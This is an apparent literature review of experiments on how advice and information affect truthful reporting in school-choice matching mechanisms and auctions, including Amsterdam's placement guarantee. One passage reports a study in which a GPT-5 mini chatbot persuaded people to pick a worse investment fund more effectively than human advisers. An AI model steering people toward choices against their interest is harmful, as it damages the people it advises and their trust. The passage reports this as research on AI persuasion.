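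One group then read that truthful reporting gives the best chance of a favoured school, so they should rank the schools by their true value. Another group read that top schools attract many applicants, so they should be realistic and put their local school first if it was quite good. That is bad advice under TTC, but it came from a Boston parents' forum, according to Hakimov and Kübler's *Experiments On Matching Markets*. A third group read both pieces of advice, and a fourth read neither.

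| Advice | Students | Ranked truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 73% |
| Correct | 28 | 50% |
| Wrong | 29 | 28% |
| Both | 26 | 42% |

Students who read the correct advice were more truthful than those who read the wrong advice, but less truthful than those who read none. The 23-point gap between correct advice and no advice is only marginally significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from a 48-point fall to a 2-point rise. The evidence that wrong advice reduced truthfulness is much stronger.

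The instructions presented the advice as an example of what people might read in a newspaper or hear by word of mouth. Guillen and Hing chose this wording so that nobody would follow the advice just to please them, but it also gave students little reason to believe the advice. Students needed less trust to accept the wrong advice, because anyone can see why a popular school might be hard to get into. They had to take the correct advice on trust, since it came with no explanation of why the mechanism rewards truthful reporting.

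Advice may also have made some students think about strategy when they would otherwise have copied the payments in order. In the journal version, Guillen and Hing (2014) suggest that high rates of truthful ranking may just reflect a default, and the reversed-mechanism experiments later suggested the same.

Afterwards, the students said whether they would reconsider their choice if they could play again. Of the 20 who had ranked the $20 school first and got it, only one said they would. All nine who had ranked it first but ended up at the $5 school said they would. Both groups had made the right first choice, but they judged it by the school they got.

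### Advice from a lecturer

Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, had more success in a real course. They asked first-year economics students which of three essay topics they most wanted to write about, and most students named the same one. The lecturer then announced that TTC would spread the students evenly across the topics. Because the students had named their favourites before they had any reason to misreport, the researchers could tell who misreported later.

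Some students read a description of TTC, others read only that truthful ranking was in their interest, and the rest read both. Hakimov and Kübler report that 81 percent ranked truthfully with the description alone and 94 percent with both, so adding the advice cut misreports by about two-thirds.

Students who read both the description and the advice were less truthful than those who read only the advice. This fits the idea that reading about pointing and trading makes people look for a clever move. The evidence for the description's effect is weaker than the evidence for the advice's. The working paper, *How to get truthful reporting in matching markets* (2015), calls the negative effect significant, but Hakimov and Kübler report it only for a subsample of the students.

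A lecturer is a more credible source than an unnamed newspaper, which may be why the advice worked here and not in Sydney. But the two experiments also differed in participants, wording and stakes, and nobody has varied the source alone.

The Sydney result looks like the exception, because truthful ranking rose in three other studies. In an experiment described by Hakimov and Kübler, Koutout and colleagues advised people to rank truthfully under deferred acceptance (DA), which raised truthful ranking by 19 percentage points. Braun and colleagues found more truthful ranking when they told participants that DA is strategy-proof and offered them a proof in words. Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice*, also found a large increase under DA.

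### Separating obedience from understanding

Participants who follow an experimenter's advice may understand it, trust the experimenter, or just do what they think the experimenter wants. Economists call the last an experimenter demand effect. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this effect in auctions and subtract it from the total effect of advice.

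In the experiment, 252 students at Osaka University bid in groups of three for two identical objects. Each bidder had one value for a first object and a lower or equal value for a second, and submitted a bid for each. In the Vickrey auction, which extends the second-price auction to several objects, the two highest bids win, and the winners pay amounts set by their rivals' losing bids.

Suppose your values are 800 and 300 yen, and your rivals' bids are 600, 400, 350 and 200. If you bid your values, you win one object, pay 400 and gain 400. If you raise your second bid to 650, you win both objects and pay 600 + 400 = 1,000 for objects worth 1,100 to you, so your gain falls to 100.

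Other groups played an auction in which winners pay what they bid, as in a first-price auction. In both auctions, the experimenter gave half of the groups the same advice, that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their values regardless of what others bid, and asked them to consider carefully whether this was true or false.

| Bids exactly equal to value | Without advice | With advice | Change in points |
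|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction | 20.6% | 46.9% | +26.3 |
| Pay-your-bid auction | 5.8% | 8.3% | +2.5 |

The advice is false in the pay-your-bid auction, so Masuda and colleagues attribute the 2.5-point increase there entirely to obedience. They subtract it from 26.3 points and call the remaining 23.8 points the net effect of advice.

This subtraction works only if the pressure to obey is the same in both auctions, and it probably isn't. In the pay-your-bid auction, a bidder can easily see that bidding her full value leaves her no profit. In the Vickrey auction, a confused bidder sees nothing wrong with the advice. Someone who follows advice unless it is plainly false would follow it only in the Vickrey auction, and the subtraction would count her as part of the net effect even though she didn't understand the auction. A stricter test would give Vickrey bidders false advice that sounds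 plausible, such as to bid 10 percent above their values. The wrong advice in Sydney was also plausible, and students there seem to have followed it.

The results contain some evidence of understanding. Before getting any advice, bidders took a 17-question quiz on the rules. Without advice, those with perfect scores bid truthfully 21 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, so knowing the rules was not enough for them to find the best strategy. With advice, the rates were 52 and 36 percent. Knowing the rules may have helped bidders verify the advice. But the difference between the two groups' gains was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for lasting differences between bidders.

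Masuda and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 24.0 to 28.7 points for the 26.3-point increase. That is too narrow, because they treated all the bids as independent, although each person made 50 of them. In the extreme case, where each person was either always or never truthful, the margin of error would be about 17 points either way. It would still be clear that the advice had an effect, but the size of the effect would be much less certain.

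The advice worked at once and did not wear off. Bidders who got it bid truthfully 47 percent of the time in both the first 13 rounds and the last 12. They still bid too high 45 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent without advice. Their average profit rose from 122 to 137 yen per auction.

A single sentence of advice also increased truthful bidding more than a change of auction format did. Masuda and colleagues ran an ascending-clock version, the Ausubel auction, in which bidders reduce the number of objects they ask for as the price rises. Winners in a clock auction never reveal how high they would have gone, so the comparison uses only losing bids. Without advice, 31 percent of these were truthful in the clock auction and 24 percent in the sealed-bid auction. With advice, the rates were 39 and 55 percent. Advice may not outperform the clock when there is only one object, because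 truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the ordinary single-object clock auction but only an equilibrium in the Ausubel auction.

### Advice from other participants

Parents usually hear from other parents as well as from officials. In Ding and Schotter's *Matching and chatting* (2017), participants submitted a list on their own, chatted with another participant, and then submitted a list again. Hakimov and Kübler report that people who chatted were more likely to change their lists and earned more on average, under both DA and the Boston mechanism. They did not become significantly more truthful. Under DA, people can earn more without becoming more truthful because most false lists are harmless, so a person can replace a false list that lowers their earnings with one that doesn't. Schotter's *Chatting and Matching* (2023) concludes that people tend to follow advice from chats and usually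 benefit from it.

Advice passed from one cohort to the next did worse. In *Learning and Mechanism Design* (Ding and Schotter, 2019), five students competed for places at three schools. Some groups played 20 rounds. Others played once, then advised the person who would take their place and earned 20 percent of that person's earnings.

Hakimov and Kübler report results from an earlier version of the paper. Among people who played DA repeatedly, truthful ranking rose from 64 to 77 percent over the 20 rounds. In the chains of advice, it fell from 72 percent in the first five rounds to 44 percent in the last five. Under the Boston mechanism, where truthful ranking can leave people worse off, advice made them more truthful, so in both mechanisms it moved people away from what the rules reward.

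Bad advice can survive because each adviser sees only one result. Suppose Ann, in the earlier example, ranks X first under DA, is rejected there and gets Y. She may tell the next parent that she wasted her first choice. If she had ranked Y first, she would also have got Y, and might say that playing safe had worked. Either story encourages the next parent to play safe. The Sydney students' answers suggest that people do judge their lists this way. Someone who plays 20 rounds has a chance to notice that safe lists never help.

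Correct advice was more persuasive than wrong advice, measured by the share of choices it changed out of those it could have changed. Hakimov and Kübler conclude instead that people are more likely to follow wrong advice. Advice to swap the top two schools raised the share of people who did so from 32 to 74 percent, which is 42 of a possible 68 points, or about 62 percent. Correct advice raised truthful ranking from 54 to 88 percent. That is a smaller increase, but more people were truthful to begin with, so it is 34 of a possible 46 points, or about 74 percent. The decline in truthful ranking therefore seems to come from how much bad advice people gave and from their willingness to follow advice of either kind.

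Official advice is more often correct than advice from other sources. After their experiment with American medical students, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked participants what advice they had received about the real match. Of those who remembered advice from the match organisers, 75 percent recalled correct advice, while medical schools and other students often gave a mixture of correct and incorrect advice. Students who had received correct advice from the organisers were more likely to rank truthfully in the experiment. This doesn't show that the advice caused the difference, because careful students may be more likely both to read and remember official advice and to rank truthfully.

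### Advice from chatbots

A parent can now ask a chatbot instead of a neighbour. Two trials registered in 2026 test whether asking a chatbot helps, but neither registration includes results.

*Do Generative AI Chatbots Increase Dominant-Strategy Play in Matching Mechanisms?* (Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which 200 people rank four schools under either ordinary or reversed DA, half of them with access to a chatbot. The chatbot may answer questions about the instructions but may not recommend a list or reveal general properties of the mechanism, so it provides explanation more than advice.

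If the chatbot helps people understand the rules, more of them should find the best list under both ordinary and reversed DA. If it only encourages them to rank by payment, they will do better under ordinary DA and worse under reversed DA. With 50 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only large effects. For example, if 16 percent find the best list under reversed DA without help, as in Tokyo, the chatbot would have to raise that to about 40 percent for the trial to detect it reliably.

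The other trial involves students making real college applications in China. Chen, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *The Effect of Simulated College Admissions with AI Advice on Understanding*, planned to recruit 900 students from three high schools in the days between getting their exam scores and submitting their lists. Under the system these students use, being rejected by an ambitious first choice does not reduce their chances at later choices. Yet many apply too cautiously and end up at less selective colleges than their scores would allow.

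All the students read about the mechanism and take a quiz. Two-thirds of them also play six rounds of a simulated admission game for money, and half of these players see an AI-recommended list in each round. The advice applies only to the game and is the same for everyone, so students can't copy it into their real applications. If they then apply more ambitiously, they must have taken a general lesson from it.

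The experiment measures the selectivity of each student's real first choice and of the college that admits her. As with other admissions data, neither measure shows whether she ranked colleges truthfully. In a pilot with 109 students, playing the game without AI advice raised the selectivity of the admitting college by about 0.2 standard deviations, well within the margin of error for a group that small.

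In an experiment on a different kind of decision, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. One fund is always better, and which one depends on how much you invest at a time. For example, if fund A charges $1 per purchase and 10 percent of the final value, while fund B charges $5 and 4 percent, a $100 purchase leaves you with 99 × 0.90 = $89.10 in A and 95 × 0.96 = $91.20 in B, before any change in the index. B is better whether the index rises or falls. If you invest $50 at a time, A is always better.

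A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with people who got no advice, those whose chatbot promoted the better fund were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose it, and those whose chatbot promoted the worse fund were 29.3 points less likely to choose the better one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice.

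Human advisers working for commission swayed people in the same way but less strongly. The bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Professional financial advisers were more persuasive than the amateurs but less persuasive than the chatbot.

Choosing a fund involves no rivals and no report to a mechanism, so these figures don't show what a chatbot would do to bids or school rankings. The task does resemble a strategy-proof mechanism in that one choice is always best and people have trouble recognising it. In the fund task, the same chatbot could prevent mistakes or cause them, and most people apparently couldn't tell which it was doing.

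### When advice can replace understanding

A family that ranks schools truthfully gets the same place whether it is following the authority's advice or can prove that truthful ranking is its best strategy. For a one-time decision, relying on that advice is as reasonable as taking a prescribed medicine without studying pharmacology.

The advice has to be true of the mechanism in use, including its details. For example, a cap on the length of lists can make it wrong to tell applicants to rank truthfully under DA. In the pay-your-bid auction, bidders who followed the advice gave up all their profit.

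Honest advice about a manipulable mechanism can also make outcomes worse. Koutout and colleagues told participants that truthful ranking is risky under the Boston mechanism and suggested two alternatives. Many participants followed the suggestions, but efficiency fell, and more students and schools preferred each other to their assigned matches.

People who can't check the advice can't tell whether it is good, so they also need good grounds for trusting the adviser. Their own confidence is not enough, as the bank's chatbot shows. An operator can offer better grounds by publishing the rule and letting outsiders verify both the rule and the advice. But people who trust the operator may still not follow the advice. In the medical students' experiment, 97 percent said they trusted the organisers to run the real match correctly, yet 23 percent submitted false lists.

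Someone who knows what to do but not why may also change her mind when a neighbour recommends something else. Or she may apply the advice to a mechanism where it is wrong, as Boston's advisers feared parents would after the 2005 reform. Families therefore need to know at least which mechanism the advice is for and when it changes.

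## Experiments on when more information increases misreporting

Under a strategy-proof mechanism such as deferred acceptance (DA), a participant's best report doesn't depend on her priority, her rivals' plans or how popular a school is. Under a manipulable one such as the Boston mechanism, she can use these facts to gain by misreporting. So if information increases misreporting under DA, people are making more mistakes, but under Boston they may be playing better, and we have to look at what they gained or lost to tell.

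### The rules and the best strategy

Hermstrüwer varied what 235 participants in Bonn learned about DA or the Boston mechanism. Some read the rules with a worked example, some read only which strategy was best, and some read both. They played once, in groups of five. University A had two seats and paid €10 for each. Universities B, C and D had one seat each and paid €6.70, €2.50 and nothing, respectively. Every university gave the same three students priority over the other two, and a lottery with undisclosed results settled the order within each set.

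Under DA, the strategy text explained that a false list would never get anyone a better result, whatever the others did. Under the Boston mechanism, it said that a false list might help, and suggested one for each kind of student. Low-priority students had no real chance at A, so they could put B first. High-priority students could keep A first but put C second, because a low-priority student might already have taken B by the time A rejected them.

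| | DA, rules | DA, strategy | DA, both | Boston, rules | Boston, strategy | Boston, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked truthfully | 53% | 85% | 85% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| Submitted the suggested false list | – | – | – | 37% | 38% | 43% |
| Submitted another false list | 47% | 15% | 15% | 11% | 30% | 31% |
| Groups with a stable outcome | 3 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 |

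People who had read only the rules ranked truthfully about equally often under both mechanisms, so they did not learn from the rules alone that DA was safer. Explaining the strategy cut misreporting under DA by about two-thirds. Adding the rules did no visible harm, unlike in the essay-topic experiment, where a description of top trading cycles (TTC) seemed to weaken the lecturer's advice.

All eight DA groups that read only the strategy reached a stable outcome, so the misreports by 15 percent of their members were evidently harmless. Hermstrüwer sees a possible trade-off between transparency and stability, because only 87.5 percent of groups were stable when participants also read the rules, but that difference comes from a single group. The paper's significance tests also count students separately, although the five members of a group share one outcome. Counting whole groups instead gives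 a p-value of about 0.01 for the improvement from reading only the strategy and about 0.05 for reading both.

Under the Boston mechanism, the strategy text made people less truthful but not much more likely to follow its suggestions. Most of the extra misreports were false lists that the text had not suggested for that kind of student. The text suggested that low-priority students put B first, and 71 percent of those who had read only the rules already did so. It suggested that high-priority students put C second, which only 14 percent did after reading only the rules. The text raised this to no more than 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

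The advice about DA is easier to use because it holds whatever the others do. The advice to put C second is good only if a low-priority student has taken B. If both low-priority students put A first, a high-priority student who misses A could have had B, so following the advice loses her €4.20. She therefore has to predict whether the others will follow their own advice, and she has read only that a false list "might" help.

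Participants also rated the fairness of their outcomes from 1 to 7. Those who had read about strategy under the Boston mechanism gave higher ratings than those who had read only the rules of DA. Hermstrüwer concludes that people with this information find the Boston mechanism's outcomes fairer, but the comparison changes both the mechanism and the information. The Boston mechanism's estimated advantage is smaller when both groups read the same kind of text. It is less than half as large among those who read only about strategy, and about a fifth smaller among those who read both the rules and the strategy. Ratings of the procedure's fairness did not clearly differ. Still, participants gave no sign of finding DA fairer, although one of the main arguments for adopting it is that it prevents justified envy.

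People who read how to game the Boston mechanism also trusted the information less than those who read the rules of DA. Hermstrüwer suggests that the word "might" in the information made them uncertain. An honest organiser can hardly avoid words like "might" when the best strategy depends on what other people do.

### A participant's own priority

Many applicants know their exam scores but not how those scores compare with other applicants' scores. Meisner, Süer and colleagues tested whether this matters in an experiment with 384 people in Berlin (*Confidence and Information in Strategy-Proof School Choice*). Groups of eight competed for two seats at each of four schools. The number of puzzles a participant solved determined her priority, which was the same at every school. Some groups got easy puzzles and others got hard ones, but everyone within a group got the same puzzles.

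People tend to forget that an easy test is easy for everyone. The average rank in a group of eight is 4.5, but participants given easy puzzles guessed on average that they ranked between third and fourth, and 58 percent overestimated their rank. With hard puzzles, the average guess was just below fifth, and 56 percent underestimated their rank. The experimenters had therefore randomly varied people's confidence without changing DA.

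Participants then ranked schools in five rounds, with new payments each time and no feedback between rounds. Among those who did not learn their priority, 8 percent of lists in the easy-puzzle groups were consequential misreports, compared with 15 percent in the hard-puzzle groups. This is good evidence that pessimism causes harmful misreporting. When participants learned their true rank, the rates were 15 and 16 percent, so the information removed the difference by increasing misreporting in the overconfident, easy-puzzle groups.

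A third set of participants submitted their lists one at a time, in order of priority, and could also see how many seats each school had left. The table combines the easy-puzzle and hard-puzzle groups and leaves out the person ranked eighth, who gets the last remaining seat whatever she lists.

| Consequential misreports | Did not learn their rank | Learned their rank | Also saw the remaining seats |
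|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first or second | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Ranked third to seventh | 10% | 20% | 12% |

The top two students can have any school by listing it first, so learning their rank should reassure them. They did make fewer costly mistakes, but this improvement is uncertain. It was large only in the hard-puzzle groups, where the rate fell from 26 to 9 percent, and even there it was only marginally significant. The abstract's claim that top students always gain is stronger than the evidence supports.

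The harm to the other students is clearer. In the easy-puzzle groups, their rate of consequential misreports rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. Overconfidence had protected them, because a student who wrongly thinks she is second will list her favourite school first and may get it. If she learns she is fourth, she may give up on a school that still has a seat for her. Students ranked third and fourth were especially likely to make this mistake. Those further down had less to lose because the popular schools were usually full by their turn.

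Several of the causes discussed earlier, such as mistaking DA for the Boston mechanism and fear of disappointment, would produce this pattern, and Meisner and colleagues did not try to separate them. But if these were the only causes, nobody would make a costly mistake when the remaining seats were visible, and people still did in about 8 percent of cases. Beliefs about admission can't explain those errors, because these participants could see exactly which schools were open and still ranked a worse one above a better one.

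In an exploratory analysis, the effect of pessimism came mainly from women, and the harm from learning one's rank came mainly from men. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test for gender differences, so the pattern needs a separate test.

Real systems can seldom show applicants exactly which seats remain. Meisner and colleagues cite research on Croatia, where applicants see only approximate information about their chances and tend to overreact to it. In Inner Mongolia, students with higher scores must finalise their choices earlier. Students just below a cutoff between batches know almost exactly which seats are left, and they are more likely to apply to ambitious schools than students just above it, who know less. An authority that wants to encourage ambitious applications therefore has reason to give precise information or be careful with rough estimates.

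The instructions in the Berlin experiment did not say that truthful ranking was safe. A notice that gave families their priority and explained why a low priority is no reason to drop a school might avoid some of the harm, but the experiment did not test one.

### What other participants want and do

Pais and Pintér (2008) varied how much people knew about one another's preferences, and found that they ranked truthfully less often when they knew more. The usual explanation is that people who know nothing about their rivals default to ranking by payment. This explanation is incomplete, because confidence affected misreporting in Berlin even among people who had learned nothing about their rivals' preferences or their own rank.

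Information about what others will submit may have a similar effect. In *Monkey see, monkey do* (Guillen and Hakimov, 2014), each participant used TTC with three computer players and filled in one list for each of two situations. In the first, participants knew the computers' preferences and that the computers would report them truthfully. The second situation varied between participants. The analysis covers 180 people, mostly students at Berlin universities.

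| What participants knew in the second situation | Truthful in the first situation | Truthful in the second situation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one computer would misreport, but not how | 74% | 43% |
| One would misreport in a way that put the participant's favourite school out of reach | 59% | 28% |
| One would misreport in a way that left the favourite school within reach | 57% | 31% |
| The computers' preferences, but not what they would report | 63% | 46% |

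TTC is strategy-proof, so truthful ranking was always a best strategy. Guillen and Hakimov conclude that people misreport partly because others do. Misreporting did not differ significantly depending on whether the computer's false list affected the participant's chances of getting her favourite school, so few people seem to have been responding to a real threat.

But truthful ranking also fell by 17 points in the last row, where participants were not told of anyone misreporting. Some of the decline in the other rows may therefore come from not knowing the others' lists. In the first situation, participants could work out the result by following the procedure, without understanding why truthful ranking is safe, but most could not do this in the second. Participants also filled in both lists at the same time, and may have assumed that two different situations called for two different answers.

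Comparing the second situations with each other avoids some of these problems. Participants were less truthful when they knew exactly how a computer would misreport (28 and 31 percent) than when they knew only the computers' preferences (46 percent). The difference between 28 and 46 percent is statistically significant, while the difference between 31 and 46 percent is only marginally so. This is modest evidence for imitation, but it gives organisers a reason not to publicise how many families misreport, even as a warning.

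Under the Boston mechanism, people benefit from knowing what others will do, but families often guess badly. In Amsterdam, for example, many thought that undersubscribed schools were full. Basteck and Mantovani (2021), in *Aiding Applicants*, tested whether an authority could help by publishing how many applicants had put each school first in the past.

In Berlin, 192 people played in groups of 16, with four seats at each of four schools. Everyone played five rounds with each of two sets of preferences. After each round, half the participants saw how many people had listed each school first. The researchers calculated each participant's best reply, the list that would have earned her the most on average over many simulated lotteries, given what the others submitted.

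| | First set of preferences, no counts | First set, with counts | Second set, no counts | Second set, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies, all participants | 19% | 34% | 21% | 30% |
| Average expected payoff | 9.28 | 9.51 | 9.76 | 10.13 |

The counts reduced truthful ranking by about a third, which was mostly an improvement. Participants lost 37 percent less to strategic mistakes with the first set of preferences and 48 percent less with the second. They did better with raw counts than Hermstrüwer's participants did with a suggested strategy. But they had several rounds to use the counts and his participants had only one, so the experiments can't show which kind of information works better.

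With the first set of preferences and no counts, people who scored above the median on a puzzle test were 4.3 times as likely as the others to submit a best reply. With the counts, they were 1.7 times as likely. But the gap in earnings did not shrink. With those same preferences, false lists that earned less than a truthful one also became more common when people saw the counts, and the lowest-scoring fifth fell further behind the highest-scoring fifth. The least able participants seem to have learned that they should act on the counts without learning how. Basteck and Mantovani conclude that the counts help many applicants but don't fully remove the disadvantage of the less able.

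### Exact payoffs

Economists often pay people for stating how likely they think something is, using a rule that rewards honest answers. Such a rule is a strategy-proof mechanism with only one participant. A common one, the binarized scoring rule, turns the answer into a chance of winning a fixed prize. If you say that an event has probability *r*, you win with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. If you really believe the probability is *p*, your overall chance of winning is

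1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *r* = *p*. The rule doesn't depend on your attitude to risk, because the prize is fixed and you only need to want the best chance of getting it.

Suppose you think an event has a 20 percent chance of happening.

| Your answer | Chance of winning if it happens | Chance of winning if it doesn't | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 96% | 84% |
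| 30% | 51% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that clear information about these incentives led people to give more false answers, which tended to be too close to the middle. People may give such answers because, as the table shows, moving from 20 to 30 percent raises their chance of winning in the bad case by 15 points and lowers it in the good case by only 5. That looks attractive unless they also consider that the good case is four times as likely. Since the overall loss is only one point, experience would hardly correct the mistake.

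Exact payoffs, like the rules of DA, can show people that their choice involves a trade-off without showing them that honesty is the best way to resolve it. Meisner and colleagues used a payoff rule of this kind when they asked participants to guess their rank. Citing this research, they left out the exact details. Experimenters can leave out the formula and still truthfully say that an honest answer gives the best chance of winning.

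### Weaknesses that are hard to see

If people respond to the opportunities they notice, a mechanism with a weakness that is hard to notice might produce more truthful reports than a strategy-proof one. Troyan and Morrill (2020) propose a criterion for which weaknesses are easy to see. A manipulation is a false report that gains something in at least one situation. They call it obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from reporting truthfully, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from reporting truthfully. A mechanism is not obviously manipulable if it has no obvious manipulations.

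In the earlier example, Ann has an obvious manipulation under the Boston mechanism. A truthful list could leave her at Z, her last choice, but putting Y first guarantees her Y. She can see this without knowing what anyone else will do.

Efficiency-adjusted DA is manipulable, but not obviously so. It first runs ordinary DA, then looks for a student who temporarily held a seat, caused someone else's rejection, and later lost the seat. Her application to that school didn't help her and may have hurt others. If she agreed beforehand to waive her priority in such cases, the mechanism removes the school from her list and runs DA again. The waiver can't affect her own place, but it may help other students.

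An example shows how someone could exploit this. Each school has one seat, and all three students have agreed to the waiver.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gia's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Hal's preferences | Z | X | Y |
| Ida's preferences | Z | Y | X |
| Priority at X | Hal | Gia | Ida |
| Priority at Y | Gia | Hal | Ida |
| Priority at Z | Gia | Ida | Hal |

If everyone is truthful, Z chooses Ida over Hal, Hal takes X from Gia, and Gia gets Y, so the mechanism adjusts nothing. If Gia instead lists X, Z, Y, she loses X to Hal, then applies to Z and displaces Ida, who goes to Y. Ida's temporary place at Z caused Hal's rejection, so the mechanism removes Z from her list and starts again. This time Hal gets Z, Ida gets Y, and Gia gets X, her first choice.

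Gia's trick worked only because she pretended to want the school she liked least. If Ida had not agreed to the waiver, Gia would have been assigned to that school.

| | Best possible result | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, truthful, Boston mechanism | First choice | Third choice |
| Ann, Y first, Boston mechanism | Second choice | Second choice |
| Gia, truthful, efficiency-adjusted DA | First choice | Second choice |
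| Gia, false list, efficiency-adjusted DA | First choice | Third choice |

By this test, Gia's false list looks no better than the truth in the best case and worse in the worst case. She would need to know a lot about Hal and Ida to see that it helps her. Chen and Möller (2024), in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent*, likewise argue that gaming this mechanism successfully typically requires information that students are unlikely to have.

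Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2022), in *School Choice with Consent*, compared efficiency-adjusted DA with ordinary DA in an online experiment with 500 people. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of five, each with a fixed role, and could see everyone's payoffs and priorities. One version of efficiency-adjusted DA asked them to agree to the waiver, another let them object to it, and a third imposed it.

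| | Ordinary DA | Agree to waiver | Object to waiver | Compulsory waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked truthfully | 44% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Efficient outcomes | 6% | 44% | 55% | 80% |

Across the three versions of the adjusted mechanism, which is manipulable, 67 percent of lists were truthful, compared with 44 percent under ordinary DA, which is strategy-proof. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that the adjusted mechanism was too complicated for people to think of a promising manipulation, so they ranked the schools truthfully. They also suggest that people trusted a mechanism designed to get them into better schools. Participants who benefited more from the adjustment were more truthful. But of the three versions, the compulsory waiver gave the best outcomes and the fewest truthful lists, so better outcomes can't be the only reason.

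The instructions could also have contributed to greater truthfulness under efficiency-adjusted DA. Participants using it read that the waiver would never affect their own assignment and might help others, while those using ordinary DA had no such reassurance. The parents in Colchester, however, were about equally truthful under both mechanisms.

Cerrone and colleagues did not tell participants in any version whether truthful ranking was best, so their results can't show what would happen if people learned about the weakness. Most participants did not exploit it, even when they knew everyone's payoffs and priorities for 20 rounds. A general warning that false lists sometimes work could still do harm. Hermstrüwer's participants responded to a similar statement about the Boston mechanism by submitting more false lists, mostly not the ones he had suggested. Gia's manipulation is harder to find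 than any of his, so people who looked for one would probably hurt themselves more often than they gained.

A direct test would randomly divide participants using efficiency-adjusted DA into three groups. One would read only the rules, another would also read that truthful ranking is usually but not always best, and the third would see an example like Gia's. If truthful ranking fell sharply in the third group, the high rate in the original experiment would depend on people not knowing about the weakness. A school authority could not then rely on that rate once parents began to share examples.

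## What school authorities and auction operators disclose

A mechanism's weakness is harder to keep from parents than from participants in an experiment, because an experiment lasts an afternoon, while a school authority runs the same mechanism every year and parents talk to each other. Amsterdam's secondary schools have faced this problem since 2018, when a well-meant change to their lottery gave some families a reason to misreport.

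### Amsterdam's placement guarantee

Amsterdam used a variant of the Boston mechanism until 2014 and switched to deferred acceptance (DA) in 2015. Since 2016, each pupil has had a single lottery number that counts at every school, so the procedure works much like a serial dictatorship. Under this procedure, any pupil without a special priority can safely rank schools truthfully.

The drawback is that a pupil with a bad number is at the back of every queue and may end up far down her list, as van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek (2020) explain in *Naar een bestendig plaatsingssysteem voor VO scholen in Amsterdam*, a note for the city's school boards. To prevent this, the schools introduced a placement guarantee in 2018. (Some accounts say 2019, but *Uitslag Centrale loting en matching 2021* (2021), which announced that year's results, dates the guarantee to three years earlier.)

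The guarantee covers pupils who list at least four, six or twelve schools, depending on their level. If the lottery leaves one of them without a place, the schools add up to 4 percent more seats and find her a place at a school on her list. Under OSVO's *Procesomschrijving Centrale Loting en Matching Amsterdam*, the school boards' rules for pupils starting in 2025, a computer fills these extra seats in order of lottery number. If the seats run out, the boards negotiate a place for each remaining pupil.

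Suppose Noor has a bad lottery number. If she lists twelve schools truthfully, she gets her eighth choice, which still has room when her turn comes. If she instead fills the last five positions with popular schools she doesn't want, every school on her list may be full by then. She would then get no place through the lottery, and the guarantee might get her an extra seat at her second or third choice. But one of the popular schools might have room after all, and she would have to go there. The extra seats at her favourites might also go to pupils with better numbers, since a school with 140 places adds only five or six.

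Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek found signs of this in the 2020 lists, where oversubscribed schools appeared slightly more often in low positions. A few schools also adapted by slightly reducing their initial capacity, so that the extra 4 percent would bring them back to their normal size.

OCO's *De overstap naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2024) reports a clear increase in strategic lists since then. OCO, an independent organisation that advises Amsterdam parents, says that better-educated parents understand the system and use it, while less-educated parents don't strategise at all. In one school year it spoke to dozens of parents whose strategic list had placed their child at a school they didn't want. The popular schools change from year to year, so a school that was certain to be full one year may not be full the next.

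OSVO's *Matchingsprotocol* (2019) still described listing true preferences as optimal for pupils, which was true of DA alone but no longer of the whole procedure. *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice* (Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the school boards later stopped publishing the anonymised preference lists and each school's cutoff, the worst lottery number with which a pupil got in. Both had helped parents judge their chances. The boards were acting on earlier research in which people manipulated more when they had more information.

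The guarantee was still in place in August 2026. OCO's *Naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2026), a presentation for families applying in 2027, includes it, gives the same list lengths, and tells parents not to fill up their lists strategically. The schools have removed another reason to misreport by abolishing most priorities, such as those for siblings and for pupils from Montessori primary schools. These had counted only at the school a pupil ranked first, so using one could mean giving up the chance of a place at a preferred school. Families receive their own lottery number with the result, and a public report appears every year. OCO's list of what families can see does not include cutoffs for individual schools.

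### Whether showing the odds discourages gaming

Tasnim and colleagues argue that withholding data is the wrong response, because parents would game the lottery less if they saw how risky it is. They tested this in 2025 with about 140 parents whose children were about to enter the Amsterdam lottery. Each parent imagined preferring school A to B and B to C, and chose one of three ready-made lists. Schools X and Y were oversubscribed, and the parent did not want either.

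The mild false list replaced C with X, and the aggressive one replaced B and C with X and Y. Padding a list this way can improve a pupil's chances at the schools above the padding, but it can also leave her without a place. Parents first chose without seeing any probabilities. They then saw realistic probabilities, under which gaming was risky and gained little. Finally, they saw probabilities that gave the aggressive list a 90 percent chance of the first choice.

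| List | No probabilities | Gaming shown as risky | Gaming shown as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (A, B, C) | 80% | 57% | 40% |
| Mild (A, B, X) | 14% | 38% | 21% |
| Aggressive (A, X, Y) | 6% | 4% | 39% |

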